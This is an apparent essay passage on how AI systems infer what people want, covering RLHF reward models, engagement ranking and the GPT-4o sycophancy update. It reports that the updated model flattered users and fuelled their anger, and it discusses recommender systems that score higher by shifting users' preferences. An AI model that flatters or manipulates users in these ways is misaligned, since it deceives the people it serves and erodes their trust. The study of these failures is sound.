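For any behavior and any reward function, some decision procedure would turn that reward function into that behavior, because a procedure can produce the same behavior whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Without an assumption about the person's decision procedure, anything the system does to serve her could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

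Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R together. Suppose a man always takes the cake. These explanations all fit:

- He wants nothing, and his decision procedure is simply to take the cake.
- He gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and he maximizes his reward.
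- He gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and he minimizes his reward.

These explanations are empty, but each takes only slightly more code than a description of the behavior itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because applying p to R generates the behavior. The empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also doesn't reveal whether they want something or its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the decision procedure in a sensible explanation produces another that predicts exactly the same choices. For example, a man who eats cake could love it and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as he can. Written as a program, the second explanation is barely longer than the first.

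These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. They support this with examples rather than a proof, but the reversed explanation is a problem even if they are wrong about the length.

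### Assumptions that make the inference possible

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that β is positive. Another is Bernheim and Rangel's deference to choices, although P* needs no model of the decision process. Even comprehension tests require a normative assumption, because a wrong answer is also behavior, and it indicates characterization failure only if the person was trying to answer correctly.

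An early approach was to specify the biases in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency together from short sequences of actions. Suppose a woman sets out for a distant restaurant but goes into a nearer one as she passes the door. A model that assumes she has no biases would imply that she prefers the nearer one. Their model also allows for temptation, which is strongest when a reward is close, and her other trips can help separate the two explanations. But it defines her preference as what she wants apart from her impatience, which is the long-run criterion again.

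Tan and colleagues object that a list of known biases leaves out the ones nobody has discovered. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested learning people's biases from data along with their preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to this approach too, unless something limits the biases that the program considers. Tan and colleagues propose resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this assumption, it is implausible that the man always picks what he hates, since a shortage of time would not make anyone choose that way. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. Bernheim might question this weighting, because he suspects that people over-intellectualize when they plan.

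*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that fitting the logistic formula ranks options correctly by average utility if the errors in people's judgments are independent across options and equally likely to raise or lower each option's rating by any given amount, provided a technical condition also holds. Raters who are merely distracted may meet these conditions, but raters who overrate flattery do not, because their errors favor particular replies. The paper also proves that no method can recover this ranking from comparisons in every case, however many comparisons it uses.

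### Hidden context in pooled comparisons

The disturbance may be a real difference between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is, what instructions she had or which frame she saw. They imagine a chatbot advising high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

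Suppose reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the wealthier 80 percent and raises it by 20 for each of the others. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80 percent of comparisons favor the reply that omits the grant, so under the logistic formula with β = 1, that reply's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. The developer then trains the chatbot to leave the grant out.

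The example may suggest that the formula simply follows the majority, but it does something stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. Suppose two groups of raters value three replies as follows:

| Reply | Utility to 60% of raters | Utility to 40% of raters | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
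|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Reply A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because everybody prefers B to C. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, the model would have ranked A first, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other replies the developer included.

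Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the program which was which. In one version of the method, the replies themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the researchers pooled the two, a drop that is a sign of hidden context.

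They then ranked replies by a score near the bottom of each range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, the best version ranked the harmful reply above the safe one 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the standard method. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard method. A wide range shows that raters disagree, but not whether they want different things or some of them are mistaken.

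### Staying longer than one wants

Even without pooling, a system can misjudge what a user wants, because her behavior can conflict with her wishes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

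Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the post appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Let v be the average value of a post to the reflective self while she still wants more, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits the platform, her expected session length and the reflective self's expected utility are

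length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts she wants to see, and the second covers the posts she sees after she has had enough. With v at 2 and W at 1, different kinds of content give these results:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
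| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 5 posts to 10 can't tell whether it has doubled the user's utility or reduced it to zero. In the last row, she would expect to lose 4, so she stays away. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves her with zero utility.

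Content that is hard to put down may still be good for a user if it is also more valuable. If its value v rises with its impulsive appeal p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, her utility rises from 5 to 6 when p reaches 0.5 and falls to zero only when p is about 0.9. A platform that removed everything with impulsive appeal would make her worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. In their model, the user foresees how long she will stay, so her choices would not count as mistakes under Bernheim's test. Someone who judges welfare by choices made in the moment could accept both formulas and still deny that the extra posts make her worse off.

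### Asking Twitter users

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

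Overall, participants rated the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's. The ranking's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and its tweets made participants feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

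The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but it mostly left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the participant's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The list drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get a different result.

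The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers a single moment. The audit is good evidence against treating engagement as a measure of what people want, at least for political tweets, but it does not show that the survey answers are right. Users choose in different frames when they scroll and when they fill in a questionnaire, and nobody tested whether they misunderstood anything in either frame.

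### An update that flattered its users

Asking people directly can also mislead. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

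In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also thought that users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data might each have contributed to the sycophancy.

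A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply when he reads it. He may approve of flattery about his business plan because he mistakes it for an honest opinion, or because he knows it is flattery and enjoys the encouragement. Only the first approval rests on a misunderstanding, but the button records both the same way. Measuring his satisfaction later would help if he has learned by then that the plan was bad, but it would also favor his later view over his earlier one, as judging choices by regret does.

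### Correcting for raters' errors

Recent researchers have tried to correct for raters' errors during training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the researchers set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

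where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the biased answer's fitted score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is instead 0.02 for the three suspect choices and 0.98 for the fourth, the correct answer scores about 3.5 higher. The three suspect choices then have almost no effect, but because the formula keeps β above zero, they never count as evidence for the correct answer.

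Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to elicit cognitive biases, with simulated raters who favored the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with a variable β gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and about 1.8 percent after training with a fixed β. The gain over a fixed β depended on how well the judging model detected the bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four types detected with less than 55 percent accuracy.

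Horter and colleagues describe a bias that leads people to think an outspoken woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so an analyst can discount the answer without knowing what anyone wants. But they also describe impatience as a bias. If a language model gave less weight to the choice of the woman who takes 10 on Tuesday, it would be applying the long-run criterion to her, although she had made no factual error. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences beneath their biased ones, and acknowledge a risk of paternalism.

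*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that paid raters' working conditions may systematically shift their judgments. It presents this effect as plausible and testable, and offers a way to audit data for it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates each rater separately, using examples of that rater's own judgments, which avoids pooling different people. It first predicts whether the rater has any preference between two replies, so it doesn't force a ranking on someone who has no preference.

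*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) assumes that people often form their preferences only as they reflect. It uses conversations with a language model to help users work out how they want an AI system to behave. As with the revised lottery choices in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a user's new view deserves more trust than her old one only if she has noticed something she had overlooked. The language model's questions may also steer her answer.

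### Norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues doubt that better inference would be enough. Like Bernheim, they think people construct their preferences, and they object that a single score hides the reasons and values behind those preferences. A score also ranks every pair of options, although someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may be unable to say which is better. Tan and colleagues accept scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. They would have a general-purpose assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does instead of the user's preferences, and they think everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

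The GPT-4o case gives this proposal some support. OpenAI's written standards for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the update clearly went against them. Anyone who checked the model's replies against these standards could have objected to the flattery without first deciding what users truly preferred.

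But standards for an assistant don't remove the need to know what people want. Tan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating the other person's goals. A rule against flattery can stop a chatbot from praising a bad business plan, but the chatbot can't use that rule to decide whether to help a user who asks on Monday for a strict savings plan and on Tuesday for a way out of it.

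## How an AI system can act on an incomplete ranking

A user might ask her assistant for a strict savings plan on Monday and for a way out of it on Tuesday. The assistant could look for a true preference behind these conflicting requests, or it could follow P* and act only on comparisons that hold in every frame. To apply P*, it would ask her the same question in different frames, keep the comparisons that never reverse, and leave the other options unranked. The full procedure is still a proposal, though researchers have tested parts of it.

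### Three insurance plans

Suppose a user wants help choosing among three health insurance plans:

| Plan | Monthly premium | Most she could pay for treatment in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $4,000 |
| B | $300 | $2,000 |
| C | $220 | $5,000 |

The assistant offers her each pair of plans and then all three together. It does this once with the premium listed first and once with the treatment bill listed first. She chooses as follows:

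| Menu | Premium first | Treatment bill first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B |
| B, C | C | B |
| A, C | A | A |
| A, B, C | A | B |

She never chooses C when A is available, so P* ranks A above C. It does not rank B against either. The assistant can therefore rule out C, but A and B are both maximal. If the insurer withdraws A, nothing outranks C and the assistant has to consider C again, so it should store her comparisons rather than just delete C.

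An assistant could instead average over frames. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the preferences of language models, varies the order of two options and records how often the model picks each. An assistant that did this with the insurance user would find that she takes A over B half the time. But if it listed the premium first in three questions out of four, it would find that she takes A 75 percent of the time and recommend A. Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem with following the majority of someone's choices.

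### Pairs and incomparable options

Most developers have no data like the last row of that table, because their raters compare two replies at a time. Without choices from larger menus, P* can contain cycles. An assistant with three plans can ask about all three at once, but a developer with millions of old comparisons can't easily do this and may have to assume a model that excludes cycles.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a model that an AI system could use to act on an incomplete ranking. It gives each option a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. One option is clearly better only if it is better on every objective, and these comparisons cannot form a circle. Raters can also answer that two options are equally good or incomparable.

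Let δ be the list of differences in utility between two options, one for each objective. The probability of each answer is proportional to exp(h), where h is:

- half the sum of the differences, for "the first is better"
- minus half the sum, for "the second is better"
- α, for "equally good"
- γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β, for "incomparable".

The parameters α and β reflect how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how sensitive she is to conflict between objectives. In a made-up example, plan A has utilities of 6 for premium and 4 for protection, B has 2 and 8, and C has 3 and 1, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

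| Comparison | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| A with B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99% |
| B with C | 7% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 93% |

The usual logistic formula cannot represent the last column. If the user chose each plan half the time, the formula would rate them as equally good, so a slightly lower premium for A would make A better. But someone torn between cost and protection might still be undecided.

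Drago and colleagues' results are mathematical. They prove that with two or more objectives, any model that meets some natural requirements has a non-convex loss function, so training may settle on a fit that isn't the best. The model also needs raters who say when options are incomparable. The insurance user never says this, because she makes a definite choice in each frame. A developer could record her reversals as "incomparable", but that would be a further, untested step.

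Forcing people to choose may also give a system a bad reason to overrule them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that is unsure what a person wants and can either act or let her decide. If she is rational, the robot will always be willing to let her decide. But if she repeatedly has to choose between options she can't compare, she may pick at random. Her choices then look like errors, which weakens the robot's reason to defer to her. Benavoli et al. propose allowing incomplete preferences and having the robot defer when it is uncertain, and they support this approach with proofs.

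### When "never" is too strict

People also contradict themselves when nobody has deliberately changed the frame. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two data sets for cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice, on scales that run to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' replies, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36 percent. One person gave the same greeting and reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

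Some of these differences may be reasonable, because a program matched the prompts and similar prompts can differ in how harmful they are. But for three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning, 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

With P*, a single slip removes a comparison. Suppose the insurance user prefers A to C in every frame but gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If the assistant asks her once in each of 20 frames, she has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of never picking C. The assistant could instead keep the comparison if she picks C at most three times, which will happen 98 percent of the time. But if one of the 20 frames really makes her prefer C, the assistant will still keep the comparison 94 percent of the time. To tell a slip from a reversal, it has to repeat the question within a frame. Asking about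 three pairs three times each in 20 frames takes 180 questions. Pooling the answers of many users would spare each of them most of these questions, but would mix people who want different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues filter out people instead of comparisons. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the difference could be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters may also have different views from the others, as Goldin and Reck found with employees who ignored the default. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

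An assistant also has to decide when to stop varying the question. A new frame can only remove comparisons from P*, and a language model can produce new wordings indefinitely. If one wording calls C "our most popular plan", the user might take C over A, and P* would no longer rule out anything. The assistant can exclude that choice if the claim is false, because she was misinformed, but it needs some other reason if the claim is true.

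### What asking can settle

The assistant could show the user both downsides side by side and ask again. Her new answer deserves more trust only if she had overlooked one of them before.

Questions also take up her time and, as Sunstein points out in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic*, her limited attention. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting immediately and perhaps being corrected. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants plan A. A year in the wrong plan would cost her $500, and answering a question would take $20 worth of her time. If she can't switch later, choosing A without asking has an expected cost of 0.4 × 500 = $200, so the assistant should ask. If she can switch immediately for $30, the expected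 cost is only 0.4 × 30 = $12, so it should choose A without asking.

In tests against several alternatives, REVOIR completed more tasks and matched users' preferences better while asking fewer questions. But the method assumes that the user has an intention it can discover. If her choice between A and B depends on the frame, it isn't clear what the 60 percent probability refers to.

Language models often fail to ask clarifying questions even when doing so would help. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer it, they overwhelmingly do so without asking what the user meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations, and another in which AI agents tended to make up missing details.

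Language models also tend to fill in an incomplete ranking. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models people's rankings and asked questions that the rankings did not settle. In one test, the models compared two bundles, neither of which was better item by item. All four nearly always favored the bundle with the single best item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

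Another test added the answer option "there is not enough information to decide". This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose that option even when the ranking contained the answer. Newer models may do better, but a developer who gives a model the P* ranking of the three plans should check that the model leaves A and B unranked.

Asking users questions can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and having it installed. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

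The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. The recommendations took their answers into account, so the experiment measures the combined effect of questions and personalized advice. These results mean that a user's acceptance of the insurance assistant's plan after a few questions is weaker evidence than it seems.

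### Acting while two plans remain

If the assistant offers both A and B, the user keeps the decision and doesn't have to consider C. The order of the plans may still influence her choice. Randomizing it would keep the assistant from steering its users as a group toward one plan, but each user would still see one plan first. Offering both also doesn't help if the user has handed over the decision and can't be reached before enrollment closes.

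Leaving her in her current plan seems more cautious. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, develop a test that formalizes this caution. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ,

where θ stands for one such set of preferences and EU is expected utility. Like P*, the test requires unanimity, but it compares each policy only with doing nothing.

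If we treat the insurance user's two frames as two sets of preferences, the result depends on the plan she already has. If she is in C, the assistant may move her to A, which she prefers in both frames, but not to B, which she likes less than C when the premium comes first. If she is in B, it must leave her there. She therefore ends up with A if she started in C and with B if she started in B, even though her answers are the same.

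Inaction always passes the test because it is compared with itself. Carroll and colleagues warn that in many settings nothing else will pass. They also acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. For example, if the user's insurance plan expires tonight, the assistant could count either renewing it or letting it lapse as doing nothing, and letting it lapse would leave her uninsured.

The assistant could also choose the option that is easier to undo. If A lets her leave after a month and B binds her for a year, choosing A keeps both plans available. But this helps only if she notices that A doesn't suit her. In a pilot study for the experiment on clarifying questions, only 6 of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement. Even if she notices, she may do nothing, like the employees who stay at a default contribution rate they could change at any time. A month in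 A might also change what she wants.

Finally, the assistant could follow a decision rule. Minimax regret can choose between A and B, but it requires knowing the size of the loss in each frame, and P* provides only a ranking. Machine learning researchers have designed rules for when a program should abstain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a program slightly more than the value of a random guess for abstaining, so that it abstains when the data can't separate two treatments. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) requires a program to rank at least a set share of pairs. If the insurance assistant had to rank 80 percent of the user's three pairs, it would have to rank all of them, although P* ranks only one. Both methods suit gaps caused by too little evidence, but more evidence wouldn't settle the user's choice between A and B.

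### Preferences that the system changes

An assistant that chooses the frame can itself produce the consistent choices it is looking for. If it always lists the premium first, the user will always take A over B, and P* will rank A above B.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers reworded questions so that people's answers would better fit the formula used in training. For one formula, the new wording led to near-optimal performance more often than the original did. For another, it helped with larger data sets, but with smaller ones it made no difference or did harm. The researchers wanted to learn a better reward function, but a company could also reword questions to get answers that suit it.

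Carroll and colleagues consider systems that change what people want, not only what they say. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him want to see more. Suppose the system scores each post by the preferences Bob has at the time. The first conspiracy post scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Showing him three scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while showing him none scores 0, so the system scores highest by changing his preferences.

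Judging every post by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it can work badly for other people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write however unhappy he became. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.

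Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system, including unambiguous desirability. They find that each either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and invented, and they assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

P* gives some protection against steering if the assistant keeps old choices in the welfare-relevant domain. Once the insurance user has chosen B over A, later steering toward A can't make P* rank A above B. But P* also won't rank A above B if she changes her mind on her own. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If both choices stay in the domain,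 the assistant will never rank fast food against a healthier meal, even if Alice has thought carefully about it since. If the assistant drops the older choice, it has to be sure that its own influence didn't produce the newer one.

### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) is more hopeful about AI systems that steer people. He proposes "choice engines", which recommend one or more options after asking people about themselves and their preferences. The law could authorize or require such engines. They could rank cars as good, better and best, or enroll each employee in the retirement plan most likely to benefit her. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask people to confirm before they pick a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid that plan.

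The main attraction of using an AI system is that it can treat people differently. Sunstein gives the example of reports that tell households how much energy they use. Some people would pay to receive these reports, and others would pay to avoid them. An AI system could send the reports only to people who want them and would benefit.

He also hopes that engines will correct for present bias. Suppose a buyer turns down a car that costs $800 more but would save her $8,000 in fuel. If she has misjudged the fuel costs, an engine that recommends the car corrects a mistake. If she understands the costs and would choose it only when deciding well in advance, an engine that recommends it is applying the long-run criterion. In that case, P* gives no basis for labeling either car "Best For You".

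Sunstein similarly says that it may be hard to identify the right retirement plan for a particular worker, but that an engine could at least rule out many bad ones. An engine that did only this would be much easier to justify, because it would treat the bad plans as the insurance assistant treats C.

He also worries that companies might use engines to exploit people's biases, such as by enrolling workers in plans with high fees, and that the engines might have biases of their own. He therefore wants legal safeguards and considerable freedom for people to reject the advice. His proposal has not had a real test. He illustrates it by asking ChatGPT about large dogs and fuel-efficient cars. He praises the answer about dogs, which came close to his own tastes, but he would have had the same reason to praise an engine that only told people what they wanted to hear.

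In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein defends choice engines as compatible with John Stuart Mill's and Friedrich Hayek's respect for individual choice. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that people know best what suits them, and an engine that knew better would undermine that defense. This objection is stronger when people misunderstand their options, as the car buyer might, than when the insurance user chooses between A and B. In her case, there may be no fact about which plan she prefers for the engine to know.
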